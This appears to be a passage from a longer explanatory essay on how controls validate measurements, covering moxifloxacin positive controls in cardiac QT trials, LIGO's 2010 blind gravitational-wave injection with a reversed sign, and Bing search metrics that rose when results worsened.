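The 200 mg arm tests the dose that patients normally take. The 800 mg arm represents patients in whom the drug builds up, for instance because their liver clears it slowly or another medicine blocks its breakdown. The placebo is the negative control and shows how meals and the time of day affect the interval. At each hour, researchers take the change from baseline under the drug and subtract the change under placebo. Moxifloxacin is the positive control. The volunteers may know when they are taking it, as long as the people who read the ECGs do not know.

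Darpo found 18 such trials published in 2012, and all of them used moxifloxacin. In 13 of them, every volunteer took every treatment. The other five used separate groups, which suits drugs that need more than about a week to build up in the body.

### A rule for the drug and a rule for the control

The new drug passes if the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its largest average effect is below 10 ms. FDA chose 10 ms to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no greater than about 5 ms. With an estimated effect and its standard error (SE), the rule is

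estimate + 1.645 × SE < 10, at every time point.

The rule for moxifloxacin is in FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), a set of questions and answers about the original guidance. The answer on positive controls dates from 2008, and the 2026 revision left it alone. In the version that most trials use, moxifloxacin passes if the lower bound of its effect is above 5 ms:

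estimate − 1.645 × SE > 5, at one time point or more.

*The effects of apremilast on the QTc interval in healthy male volunteers* reports a trial that met both rules. The upper bounds for the two doses of apremilast ranged from −2.2 to 3.1 ms, far below 10 ms. The lower bounds for moxifloxacin ranged from 2.7 to 5.9 ms between one and four hours after the dose, so the control passed narrowly.

A new drug can have a clearly measurable effect on the QT interval and still pass. In one of Darpo's 18 trials, which tested a drug for restless legs, moxifloxacin lengthened the QT interval by 7.5 ms, with a 90% confidence interval of 5.3 to 9.7 ms (each end of a two-sided 90% interval is a one-sided 95% bound). It passed as a control, but it would also have passed as a new drug. A drug that fails isn't banned, but its sponsor must usually monitor patients' ECGs more closely in later trials.

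### How precise the trial must be

If the estimated effect of moxifloxacin at one time point is exactly 10 ms, the lower confidence bound is above 5 ms only if the standard error is below 3.04 ms. A trial planned around a standard error of 3.04 ms has only a 50% chance of passing when the true effect is 10 ms. Because the test is one-sided, an 80% chance requires the 5 ms between the true effect and the threshold to be about 2.5 standard errors (1.645 + 0.84) rather than 2.8, so the standard error must be 2.01 ms.

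*A Single Supratherapeutic Dose of Atogepant Does Not Affect Cardiac Repolarization* gives the planning figures needed to calculate the number of volunteers. The team assumed a standard deviation of 9 ms for the change from baseline, and a correlation of 0.15 between one person's measurements under different treatments. The variance of a volunteer's difference between moxifloxacin and placebo is therefore 2 × 9² × (1 − 0.15), or about 138 ms². With these figures, 35 volunteers are enough if each takes both treatments. A trial with separate groups would need about 40 people in each.

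However, researchers usually record ECGs at many time points, and moxifloxacin's lower bound has to exceed 5 ms at only one of them. Every extra time point adds another chance of passing by luck. If the true effect were 5 ms at three time points and the errors were independent, at least one lower bound would exceed 5 ms about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single time point. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of time points.

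| Time points tested | Error rate allowed at each | Largest SE at which an estimate of 10 ms passes | SE for an 80% chance at a given time point | Volunteers who take both treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.04 ms | 2.01 ms | 35 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 2.35 ms | 1.68 ms | 49 |
| 5 | 1% | 2.15 ms | 1.58 ms | 56 |

The apremilast and momelotinib trials both used two-sided 98% intervals for moxifloxacin. These intervals leave 1% in each tail, so they are as strict as the last row.

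If the effect lasts, the correction reduces the chance of passing by less than the table suggests. With 35 volunteers and three time points, the chance of passing at any one time point falls to 65%. But if the true effect is 10 ms at all three, the chance of passing at one or more is about 90%, using the correlations in the atogepant plan. A team that expects a short peak therefore needs more volunteers than one that expects a lasting effect.

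Other trials handle the time points differently. *Treatment with Volanesorsen, a 2′-O-Methoxyethyl-Modified Antisense Oligonucleotide Targeting APOC3 mRNA* tested moxifloxacin at two, three and four hours with Hochberg's procedure, which is slightly more lenient. All three time points pass if all three p-values are at most 5%. Otherwise, the two with the smallest p-values pass if both values are at most 2.5%. Failing that, the one with the smallest p-value passes if that value is at most 1.67%. *Phase 1 Study of the Effects of the Tuberculosis Treatment Pretomanid* averaged the effect from one to four hours and tested it once, so it needed no correction for multiple tests. The average was 10.7 ms, with a lower bound of 9.5 ms.

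The new drug needs no such correction. It has to pass at every time point, so extra ones give it more chances to fail.

### What moxifloxacin usually does, and when

In Darpo's 18 trials, the peak effect of moxifloxacin ranged from 7.5 to 19.9 ms, with a median of 11.5 ms. The largest value came from a trial that gave the drug for several days instead of once. In all 17 trials with a confidence interval, the lower bound was above 5 ms. These results probably make the method look more reliable than it is, because sponsors publish only a small fraction of these trials and may be less likely to publish one whose control failed.

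The effect usually peaks one to four hours after a tablet and depends on how much moxifloxacin is in the blood. In pooled data from 20 trials, the QTc rose by an average of 3.1 ms for each microgram of moxifloxacin per millilitre of plasma, although estimates from individual trials ranged from 1.6 to 4.8 ms.

FDA expects both the peak and the time course of the QTc effect to be reasonably similar to what moxifloxacin usually produces. If the QTc jumps before the tablet has had time to dissolve, something else caused the jump, even if the effect's lower bound is above 5 ms. An effect that looks too small also casts doubt on the trial.

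Measuring moxifloxacin in the blood is a manipulation check, which shows whether the drug arrived late or at a lower concentration than expected. Hiding the tablet in a capsule, so that volunteers can't recognize it, delays the peak concentration by about half an hour. Food is a bigger problem. *Thorough QT study of the effect of oral moxifloxacin* found that a meal lowers the peak concentration and can delay the peak effect by several hours. The meal also shortens the QTc by itself, which offsets part of the lengthening caused by the drug. Giving the placebo with the same meal corrects for this shortening, but not for the lower peak concentration or the delay.

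Some trials now base the main test of the control on its concentrations. They fit a line to all the measurements and use it to predict the effect at the average peak concentration. In *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment*, the line starts at 2.6 ms and rises by 4.4 ms per microgram per millilitre. The predicted effect is 13.0 ms at the average peak of 2.37 micrograms per millilitre, with a 90% interval of 8.8 to 17.2 ms, from only 27 people. *Assay sensitivity in "Hybrid thorough QT/QTc (TQT)" study* (2019) compared the two approaches on data from more than a hundred trials submitted to FDA and found that they gave quite consistent results for the control.

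### Trials in which the control failed

*Impact of Electrocardiographic Data Quality on Moxifloxacin Response in Thorough QT/QTc Studies* (Johannesen, Garnett and Malik, 2014) examined 198 trials that sponsors had submitted to FDA. Regulators had already judged that in 19 of them, nearly 10%, moxifloxacin's effect did not follow the expected time course, so the trials had not demonstrated assay sensitivity. The paper doesn't identify the drugs or report what happened to them. Under FDA's rules, though, a sponsor ordinarily cannot rely on such a trial to show that a drug doesn't lengthen the QT interval.

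They looked for what had gone wrong. Volunteers are supposed to lie quietly while staff take several ECGs within a few minutes, so their heart rate should barely change between recordings. In the trials with an unexpected time course, it typically varied by 6.0 beats per minute, compared with 3.9 in the others, probably because staff had not kept the volunteers still. The average peak concentration of moxifloxacin was also lower (1.8 micrograms per millilitre, compared with 2.3), but this is weak evidence, because only about a third of all 198 trials had measured it, including few of the failed ones.

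How people read the ECGs also affected precision. Johannesen and colleagues used software to align each volunteer's heartbeats and correct inconsistent markings of where the interval starts and ends. Together with steadier heart-rate measurements, this reduced the average standard error of moxifloxacin's effect from 1.20 to 1.08 ms. Achieving the same reduction by enlarging the trial would take almost a quarter more volunteers.

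Researchers disagree about whether moxifloxacin also changes the heart rate. Johannesen and colleagues assumed that it doesn't, but *Moxifloxacin Increases Heart Rate in Humans* argues that it does, and that Fridericia's formula corrects too little for the increase, which would hide some of the lengthening. The formula could also correct too much. In the apremilast trial, the value of γ that best fitted the typical volunteer was 0.26, not the formula's 0.33. If such a volunteer had a QTc of 400 ms, a rise from 60 to 65 beats per minute would add about 2.4 ms of false lengthening, which is half of the effect these trials are meant to detect.

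### The objection that moxifloxacin is too strong

The 2005 guidance asked for a positive control with an effect of about 5 ms, and moxifloxacin's effect is usually at least twice that. *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity* (*Applied Clinical Trials*), written mostly by employees of a company that runs such trials, argues for a weaker control because it would test sensitivity more rigorously.

Random noise is not the main worry here. If moxifloxacin's effect is 19.9 ms, its lower confidence bound can be above 5 ms even with a standard error as large as 9 ms, and a trial that noisy would usually miss a 5 ms effect. But the new drug would be unlikely to pass in that trial, because its upper bound would be below 10 ms only if its estimated effect were below about −5 ms.

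A trial that consistently shrinks every effect is more dangerous. If the ECG readers register only 40% of any true lengthening, with a standard error of 1 ms, a drug that adds 15 ms appears to add 6. Its upper bound is 7.6, so it passes. If moxifloxacin's true effect is 11.5 ms, it appears to add 4.6 and fails, which exposes the problem. But if its true effect is 19.9 ms, it appears to add 8.0, with a lower bound of 6.3, so it passes and the problem goes undetected.

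FDA accepts that a control with too large an effect may not show that the trial can detect an effect of 5 ms. It addresses this by looking at moxifloxacin at times other than the peak, when its effect should be close to 5 ms. Because the effect weakens as the drug leaves the body, a single dose can replace the weaker controls that researchers would otherwise have to add. On the baxdrostat trial's line, the effect falls to 5 ms when the concentration is a little under a quarter of its peak, which takes about 18 hours at moxifloxacin's usual rate of clearance. The line also predicts an effect of 2.6 ms with no moxifloxacin in the blood, so about half of that 5 ms would not depend on the drug.

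Requiring the effect to be its usual size also helps, especially if the trial has measured moxifloxacin concentrations. An apparent peak of 8 ms would not look odd beside Darpo's 18 trials. But if readers registered only 40% of the lengthening, the average slope of lengthening against concentration would also fall, from 3.1 to about 1.2 ms per microgram per millilitre, which is lower than in any of the 20 pooled trials.

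The FDA also allows a control with an effect close to 5 ms. The lower bound then only has to be above zero, but researchers need a reasonably precise estimate of the control's usual effect. Levofloxacin, an antibiotic related to moxifloxacin, is a candidate. In volunteers, 1,000 mg lengthened the QTc by at most 4.4 ms (95% interval 2.4 to 6.4), and 1,500 mg by at most 7.4 ms.

The other proposal in Applied Clinical Trials is a breakfast rich in carbohydrates, which spares volunteers an unnecessary drug. The meal shortens the QTc, but the article argues that the direction doesn't matter when the aim is to show that a trial can detect small changes. This is partly right, since a team could predict the fall in advance and use the meal to test the sign of the measurement as well as its sensitivity. But breakfast also raised the heart rate by about 9 beats per minute, so the result depends heavily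 on the formula used to correct for heart rate. The maximum shortening was 8.2 ms with Fridericia's formula and 5.6 ms with another, which makes the meal a poor standard for a 5 ms effect.

### When a trial may omit the control

A company can now often avoid a dedicated QT study by collecting ECGs and blood samples in the early trials where volunteers take increasing doses, then fitting a line or curve relating QTc to the drug's concentration in the blood. The drug passes if the upper bound of its predicted effect is below 10 ms at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. FDA calls this concentration the high clinical exposure. It is the average peak concentration under the maximum dose, in the situation that raises it most, such as kidney disease or an interaction with another medicine.

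The 2026 guidance gives two conditions, and either one makes a separate positive control unnecessary:

- The trial has measured the response at a sufficient multiple of the high clinical exposure, commonly twice that level.
- The trial has reached the high clinical exposure but, for a good reason such as safety, could not go far enough above it. Laboratory and animal studies must then show a low risk.

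In the first case, a larger dose replaces the control. If the effect is proportional to concentration, a drug that adds 5 ms at the high clinical exposure should add 10 ms at twice that level, which is easier to detect. But the larger dose doesn't test whether the measurement works. If someone has mixed up the ECG files, the drug will look harmless at any dose. FDA partly addresses this risk by requiring as much quality control as in a dedicated study.

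In the second case, the supporting evidence comes mainly from two experiments. One tests whether the drug blocks hERG, a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells and helps them recover after each beat. The other measures the QTc in animals at drug concentrations above those in patients. The animal study doesn't have to be as sensitive as a dedicated human trial for this purpose, so it is a weaker check than moxifloxacin would be.

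Both routes partly predate the 2026 revision. Clario's *ECG evaluation in early clinical trials* quotes earlier wording that waived the control at a "sufficiently high multiple" of the clinically relevant exposure. Celerion's *Should You Run a Dedicated TQT Study*, written before the revision, notes that laboratory and animal results could determine whether a trial needed a control. The 2026 text defines the reference exposure, gives twice that level as the common multiple, and sets out when laboratory and animal results can justify omitting the control.

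The FDA holds the animal study to a stricter standard when a company can't run a thorough QT study or an equivalent analysis, for example because a cancer drug is too toxic for healthy volunteers. The animal study must then be about as sensitive as a dedicated human trial. If the laboratory and animal studies are missing or don't show a low risk, regulators are reluctant to conclude without a positive control that the drug has no effect. In that case, an upper bound below 10 ms supports only the weaker conclusion that the true average effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 ms.

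## A false gravitational-wave signal injected with the wrong sign

The people who read the ECGs in a moxifloxacin trial don't know which recordings come from the control, but they know that the trial has one. Physicists looking for gravitational waves hid even whether there was a control. In 2010, a small team secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it, checked it for six months and voted to announce a discovery. Nobody noticed until afterwards that the team had injected the signal with the wrong sign.

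Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space-time that spread out from events such as the merger of two black holes. LIGO and Virgo look for them by using lasers to monitor mirrors several kilometres apart. LIGO has detectors at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, and Virgo is near Pisa. Nobody detected a gravitational wave directly until 2015, so in 2010 there was no natural signal to use as a positive control.

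### Moving the mirrors

In a hardware injection, an actuator moves a detector's mirrors as a passing gravitational wave would. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, call this an end-to-end test because the false signal passes through the detector's control system and recording equipment before reaching the analysis. A software injection, which adds the false signal to data already recorded, tests only the analysis.

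Most hardware injections are open, meaning that the analysts know when they happen. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, a page of LIGO's public data archive, lists the masses and distance that each injection simulated. It also gives the expected and recovered signal-to-noise ratios, which compare how strongly the data match a signal with how strongly noise alone usually matches it. Noise alone typically gives values from 1 to 5.

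About five people knew whether a blind injection had been made. The other analysts knew only that there might be no false signals, one or several, and they promised not to look at the data channels that would reveal an injection.

Keeping an injection secret tests whether a search can find the signal without being given its time. *Blind Injection Studies in LVC* (Hayama, 2011), seminar slides by a collaboration member, reports that a search program called Omega missed the 2010 signal because it picked out a burst of noise at Livingston nine seconds earlier. The signal was obvious when analysts ran Omega on the right moment, so Omega could easily have passed a test with an open injection. The same noise also caused a second method, which compared the two LIGO detectors directly, to miss the signal.

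A blind injection also tests people's judgement. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, who both worked on the 2010 signal, say that some scientists want to explain a surprising signal away and others want it to be real. Kanner and Weinstein argue that the possibility of a fake made both groups look at the evidence more fairly. An open injection can't test judgement in this way, because nobody has to decide whether the signal is real.

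### From the alert to the envelope

The signal arrived on 16 September 2010 at 06:42 UTC. It rose in frequency and reached the merger in less than four seconds. Kanner, then a graduate student in the United States, was on call, and an automatic message woke him at 2:40 in the morning. Nine people discussed the signal by telephone for about half an hour, then sent its estimated position to other observatories. Four groups of optical telescopes and the Swift X-ray satellite took pictures. The most likely area included part of the constellation Canis Major, so the collaboration nicknamed the event the Big Dog.

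The telescopes found no afterglow, but this was weak evidence against the signal. Two merging black holes should not emit light, and the pictures covered only a small part of the area of sky where the source could have been. Fairhurst's talk on behalf of the collaboration, *The Big Dog "GW event"!*, gives that area as more than 160 square degrees.

The analysts next estimated how often noise alone would produce something as strong. They shifted one detector's data in time by more than a wave needs to travel between the sites, so any remaining coincidences were accidental (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*). Each shifted data set was in effect a negative control. A hundred shifts showed only that noise produced such an event less than once in 23 years. The analysts then tried shifts of every multiple of five seconds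 on four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data.

The analysts found five accidental events at least as strong as the signal, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Because the search had looked in six categories, they divided the 40,000 years by six and reported a rate of one in 7,000 years. That estimate is cautious because all five accidental events paired the real recording of the signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. When the analysts left out the seconds around the signal, they found no accidental event as strong.

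The researchers also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other monitors, and found no environmental cause for the signal. They wrote a paper claiming direct evidence of gravitational waves from two merging black holes, and a separate committee reviewed the work. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review, describes the time and effort the exercise took as extreme.

On 14 March 2011, more than 300 members met in Arcadia, California, with about 100 others watching by video. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the vote to announce the signal was unanimous. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened an envelope he had carried for months, which showed that the signal was an injection.

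The envelope also held the signal's true properties. The injection imitated a neutron star merging with a black hole, but the paper had reported two black holes. The simulated source was also far from Canis Major.

### What was wrong with the signal

Within hours, the collaboration traced the mismatch to old injection software. Hayama's slides list two faults. One data stream had its sign reversed, so its peaks became troughs and vice versa. The software had also computed the waveform only to order 2.5, while the analysis used order 3.5. Physicists calculate these waveforms as a series of ever smaller corrections, numbered in half steps.

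In the collaboration's paper *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals*, Aasi, Abadie and colleagues (2013) confirm both faults and report a third, a bug that set one term of the waveform to zero. Unlike the slides, they write that the sign was wrong at both Hanford and Livingston. The two accounts are compatible if Virgo's signal was the one whose sign differed from the other two, because only the relative signs matter, and reversing both LIGO signals changes these in the same way as reversing Virgo's alone. The 2011 search paper doesn't mention the sign error.

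### Why the search still found it

The search compares each detector's data with thousands of template waveforms. It can't know the phase of an arriving wave (where in its cycle the wave is), so it allows for every phase and keeps the strongest match. Reversing a signal shifts its phase by half a cycle, which leaves the strength of the match unchanged. The search then combines the strengths at the two sites:

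*ρ* = √(*ρ*²(Hanford) + *ρ*²(Livingston)).

Hanford recorded a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 and Livingston 10. The combined ratio is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 18, and squaring would remove a sign even if there were one. The search reduced this to 12.5 because the signal's shape didn't fit the templates perfectly. The sign error didn't contribute to that reduction, but the waveform error and the use of templates for non-spinning objects may each have done so.

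Virgo did not contribute to this result because it was about four times less sensitive than the LIGO detectors, and the signal in its data was below the search's threshold of 5.5. The search score does not depend on sign, so the control passed with a single sign error. In the earlier table of cancelling sign errors, a miswired control passes only if the score is also reversed.

Another search, which looked for short bursts of any shape, estimated that noise would produce a similar event every 3.3 years. The signal therefore missed the search's threshold of one such event every eight years. The reversed sign could have lowered the signal's score because this search uses the agreement between detectors, although Virgo's signal was weak.

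### Why the location was wrong

To locate a source, analysts have to compare the detectors with one another. A wave reaches Hanford and Livingston at slightly different times, and the delay places its source somewhere on a ring in the sky. To narrow this down, they use the strength and phase of the signal at each site. The signal a detector records is

*s* = *F*₊*h*₊ + *F*ₓ*h*ₓ,

where *h*₊ and *h*ₓ are the two components of the wave, and *F*₊ and *F*ₓ are the detector's sensitivities to them. These sensitivities depend on the direction of the source and can be positive or negative. If Virgo's signal has the wrong sign relative to LIGO's, the analysis will favour directions in which Virgo would have responded the opposite way. The ring itself should have been about right, because both LIGO signals had the same error, but the reversed sign would have moved the estimated position along it.

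Virgo's signal was too weak to count in the search, but it greatly affected the estimated location. Aasi and colleagues report that the sign error strongly biased estimates of properties such as position.

Abadie and colleagues give a milder account. They combined the ranges from several waveform models and found the result was consistent with most of the injected values, including the position. Both accounts can be true, since a very wide range may include the right value even when the most likely value is wrong. However, the telescopes had to point at a specific part of the sky, and they pointed at the wrong part.

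### Before and after the correction

After the opening, Aasi and colleagues repeated the analysis with templates that stopped at order 2.5 and with the sign reversed for the two LIGO sites, to match the injected signal. The table compares their results with the pre-opening estimates that Fairhurst and the collaboration reported. Masses are in units of the Sun's mass, and brackets show 90% intervals.

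| Property | Before the opening | After the correction | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirp mass | 4.4 to 5.2 | 4.94 (4.90 to 4.97) | 4.96 |
| Heavier mass divided by lighter | 1 to 4 | 14.6 (12.1 to 16.7) | 14.3 |
| Spin of the heavier object (0 to 1) | above 0.67 | measured to about 10% | 0.57 |
| Position | includes Canis Major | several regions along an arc | not near Canis Major |

The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that largely determines how quickly the frequency rises:

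chirp mass = (*m*₁*m*₂)^(3/5) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)^(1/5).

Very different pairs of objects can have the same chirp mass. The injected objects had 24.81 and 1.74 times the Sun's mass, but two black holes of 5.7 solar masses each would have almost the same chirp mass, so the analysts got the chirp mass right but misidentified the objects. Even at the highest mass ratio in their estimate, 4, the lighter object would have had about three solar masses, roughly the most a neutron star can have. Their spin estimate also excluded the true value.

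Aasi and colleagues also got the wrong answer when they used templates of the correct order but assumed no spin. They again inferred two black holes, of 5.7 and 5.0 solar masses. The interval for the chirp mass was narrow, 4.60 to 4.66, and did not contain the injected value. However, the data strongly favoured the model with spin, so an analyst who compared the two models would have chosen the right one.

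The corrected analysis shows that the known faults explain most of the mismatch. It is weaker evidence that the method would measure a real signal correctly, because the analysts already knew the answer and had built the injection's errors into their templates. Those errors included a cutoff at order 2.5, which a real wave doesn't have.

If the collaboration had checked only whether the search found the signal, the test would have passed, and the faults might have stayed in the software for the next test. Comparing the recovered and expected signal-to-noise ratios, as for the open injections, would also have missed the sign error, because these ratios ignore sign. Comparing the position exposed the error, because position depends on the sign. A team that injects a known effect should therefore record all its properties and check at least one that would change if the control were reversed.

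### When the true value is uncertain

You can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the control or the measurement is at fault. Aasi and colleagues also analysed an open hardware injection that imitated a very strong signal from two neutron stars, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 36. Most of the models recovered the masses well. But the injected distance was 5.94 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years), while the estimates were between 3.1 and 3.7, and no interval extended above 4.2. Aasi and colleagues suggest that the cause could have been an unlucky pattern of noise, a disturbance in the detector or a fault in the injection, but they don't settle which.

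Even the Big Dog's injected distance is in dispute. Aasi and colleagues give 24.37 megaparsecs, but Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, give 9.74. Before the injection was revealed, the collaboration had estimated 60 to 180 million light-years, or about 18 to 55 megaparsecs, which was right only if the larger figure is correct. The difference also matters for judging how sensitive the old search was, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so a factor of 2.5 in distance is a factor of nearly 16 in volume.

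Hidden injections can also cast doubt on real signals. When LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, members of the collaboration had to rule out another fake before reusing their checklist from 2010. A member of the 2010 injection team told them that no injection team was active. They still asked to see the secret channel and found nothing in it.

Such checks are necessary because written records can be incomplete. Fong and colleagues ran modern search software on LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce a signal this convincing about once in a billion years. Neither the public list of injections nor LIGO's own records had an entry within four hours of it. But the data had a sharp spike at the moment of the merger, as if someone had cut off a false signal too early.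 The researchers obtained the unpublished recordings of the channels that move the mirrors at LIGO's Livingston detector, and found the same rising signal in the channel for blind injections.

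## Bing's search metrics that rose when results got worse

A bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results, and two of the company's main measures of success went up. The bug accidentally tested Bing's metrics, whereas the people who injected the false signal at LIGO did so to test their colleagues.

Web companies test changes with randomized experiments, also called A/B tests. They randomly assign users to either the existing product or a changed version, then compare what the two groups do. They judge the outcome by a score chosen beforehand, called the overall evaluation criterion. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a simple case from Microsoft's property site, which earned a fee when visitors went on to partner sites. The team compared six designs for the box where visitors searched for homes, using average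 revenue per user as the score. The best design raised revenue per user by almost 10%.

Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, so a company mostly uses its metrics to reject ideas. If a metric rises when results get worse, the company will reject its good ideas and release the bad ones.

### A control that nobody planned

Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, to increase Bing's share of all web searches and its revenue per search. Queries per user and revenue per user therefore seemed like natural metrics for an experiment. Under the bug, queries per user rose by more than 10%, not counting immediate repeats of the same query, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. If the increases had been exactly 10% and 30%, revenue per search would have risen by about 18%, so the broken version would have looked like a success on both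 goals.

The bug served as an unplanned control because people could tell that the results were worse without consulting either metric. In the earlier notation for reversals, *c* was −1 and both metrics rose, so *s* was −1 for both. The bug was less informative than a planned control would have been, because nobody had declared a direction or chosen how bad the results should be, and Kohavi and colleagues call both rises significant but give no confidence intervals.

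Their explanation is that people who get poor results have to search again, and that they click on more advertisements because the advertisements look more useful beside bad results. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere. In *What Matters in a Measure* (2024), Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, who have all worked on search at Microsoft, call income "a loose proxy at best" for the value of a search engine.

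### Splitting queries into three factors

To find a better score, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session).

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when results get worse.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
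|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Bad results, first month | 1,000 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 22,540 |
| Bad results, a later month | 1,000 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 18,400 |

In the first month, people need 15% more queries to find what they want, but few have given up on the search engine, so total queries rise by almost 13%. The total would not drop below its original level until sessions per user had fallen by 13%, and a short experiment would probably end before that happened.

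The number of users can't be part of the score, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session is hard to interpret, because it falls both when people find their answer at the first attempt and when they give up after it. Kohavi and colleagues would reduce it only if people complete their tasks. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi's team made it a key part of Bing's score.

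### Making search worse on purpose

This reasoning predicts that bad results raise queries per session immediately and lower sessions per user later. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) deliberately made search results worse to see what users would do. For 47 days in early 2011, about half of 2.2 million users of a large commercial search engine got their results from an older, less accurate ranking program. The manipulation check was NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, on which the old program scored about 3 points lower.

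On the first day, queries per session were 2.5% higher in the degraded group, a difference of more than five standard errors. Sessions per user rose for three days, then began to fall, but the fall took almost two weeks to become significant. Song and colleagues advise experimenters not to celebrate when a change looks good in its first few days.

They attribute the early rise in sessions to people working harder to complete their searches, but it could also be chance. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected at the end of a three-week experiment. They also found no experiment in which users' adjustment to a change had turned a significant effect into a significant one in the opposite direction. The immediate rise in queries per session is much stronger evidence of a reversed metric.

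The average also understates the harm to some users. Almost every query had some change in its top ten results, but the first three, which most people look at, often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore selected about 450 queries whose top results human judges had rated much worse under the old program. Among people who first made one of these searches after the third week, sessions per user fell by 5% within days compared with people who had made the same searches and got good results, and the gap later reached 20%.

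These users also changed what they searched for. The share of their queries meant only to reach a site they already had in mind, such as Facebook, rose from about 40% to as much as 64%. Such queries nearly always end in a click. The share of queries with a click fell in the first week, as it should, but then recovered to about the same level as in the other group, even though these users were still getting bad results and coming back less often. A team that measured clicks only in the last weeks would have missed the damage.

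### A slower page is a different control

Engineers can also slow a page down on purpose as a control, and they can set the delay to the millisecond. Kohavi and colleagues cite research from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds badly hurt revenue and users' experience.

Revenue per user falls when pages are slow but rises when results are bad. A team that tested this metric only by slowing the page would conclude that it moves in the right direction, and would then misread the next ranking change. A company needs a control of the same kind as the changes it wants to judge.

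Delays can also distort the measurement. In one Microsoft experiment, extra code slowed the page slightly whenever someone clicked on a result, and recorded clicks went up. Websites often record a click by sending a small request to a server as the user leaves the page, but several browsers cancelled many of these requests, and Safari sometimes lost more than half. The delay gave the requests more time to arrive. If a delay cut real clicks from 1,000 to 990 but raised the recorded share from 80% to 85%, recorded clicks would rise from 800 to about 842. The team could detect the error by looking at each browser separately, because Internet Explorer did not cancel the requests, so it should not have shown the rise.

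### Scoring a metric on past experiments

A company that has run thousands of experiments can reuse many of them as controls. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, describe how Bing collected more than 100 past experiments, including some with known bugs that had hurt users, and labelled each as good or bad for users. When someone proposes a new metric, software calculates it for these experiments and compares its changes with the labels.

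Labelling the experiments is hard, partly because Bing's decision to release a change is a poor guide. It released some changes for technical reasons and ran some experiments only to learn about users. Labels based on the existing metrics would favour those metrics. A panel therefore reviewed each experiment with its owner, using user studies and feedback as well as the metrics. Dmitriev and Wu warn that a collection of experiments chosen for being interesting is biased, and recommend repeating the analysis on a random sample of recent experiments.

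They measure a metric's sensitivity by the share of experiments in which it moves significantly. Their main score, label agreement, also considers direction:

agreement = max(*N*₊, *N*₋) / *N*.

*N* is the number of experiments, *N*₊ is the number in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label, and *N*₋ is the number in which it moved significantly the other way. The score uses the larger of *N*₊ and *N*₋ to allow for metrics such as loading time, where lower is better. Like Z′, it therefore ignores sign, so a metric that reliably rises when users are worse off can score as well as one that reliably falls. For this reason, Dmitriev and Wu report the direction beside the score. The better direction was negative for queries per user, queries per session and the click rate on advertisements, so the reversal seen under the 2012 bug also appeared in other experiments.

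Of the common metrics compared, sessions per user had the lowest agreement. The click rate on web results had some of the highest, which fits another degradation experiment. In *Fading Away*, Thomas, Scholer and Moffat (2013) compared a commercial search system with a deliberately worse version and found that people avoided choosing the poor results.

Such a collection can also show the effect of small changes to a metric. Bing had measured effort by the time until a user's first click. When Dmitriev and Wu counted only clicks after which the user stayed away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds, sensitivity nearly doubled and agreement tripled, with no more disagreements than before. Changing the 30 seconds to 15 or 60 made little difference to the five metrics they tried.

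ShareChat, an Indian company with two short-video platforms, uses past experiments in a similar way. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, score each metric on three kinds of error:

- False positives, which they count in experiments where both groups get the same product. These A/A tests are negative controls, and about 5% of them should be significant at the usual level.
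- Missed effects, which they count in experiments where something substantial changed, such as the architecture of the recommendation model.
- Sign errors, where the metric moves significantly in the wrong direction in an experiment with a known outcome.

Three of the metrics, including daily active users and time spent on the platform, had no sign errors. Using a suitable set of metrics together led to 35% fewer missed effects than using daily active users alone.

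### The right direction but hardly any movement

*Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Shi, 2016) names directionality and sensitivity as the two fundamental qualities of a goal metric. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports a trade-off between them across experiments, and sessions per user is a good example. Almost everyone agrees that more visits are a good sign, but if people's need to search stays the same, sessions per user can rise only when they leave a rival search engine, and few changes cause that within a few weeks.

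The degradation experiment shows roughly how insensitive such metrics are. People in the degraded group used the search engine on 0.335% fewer days, with a p-value of 0.004. This implies a standard error of about 0.12% and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.33%. Even with 2.2 million users and a clearly worse ranking, the effect was barely large enough to detect reliably. Detecting an improvement with a tenth of that effect would take 100 times as many users.

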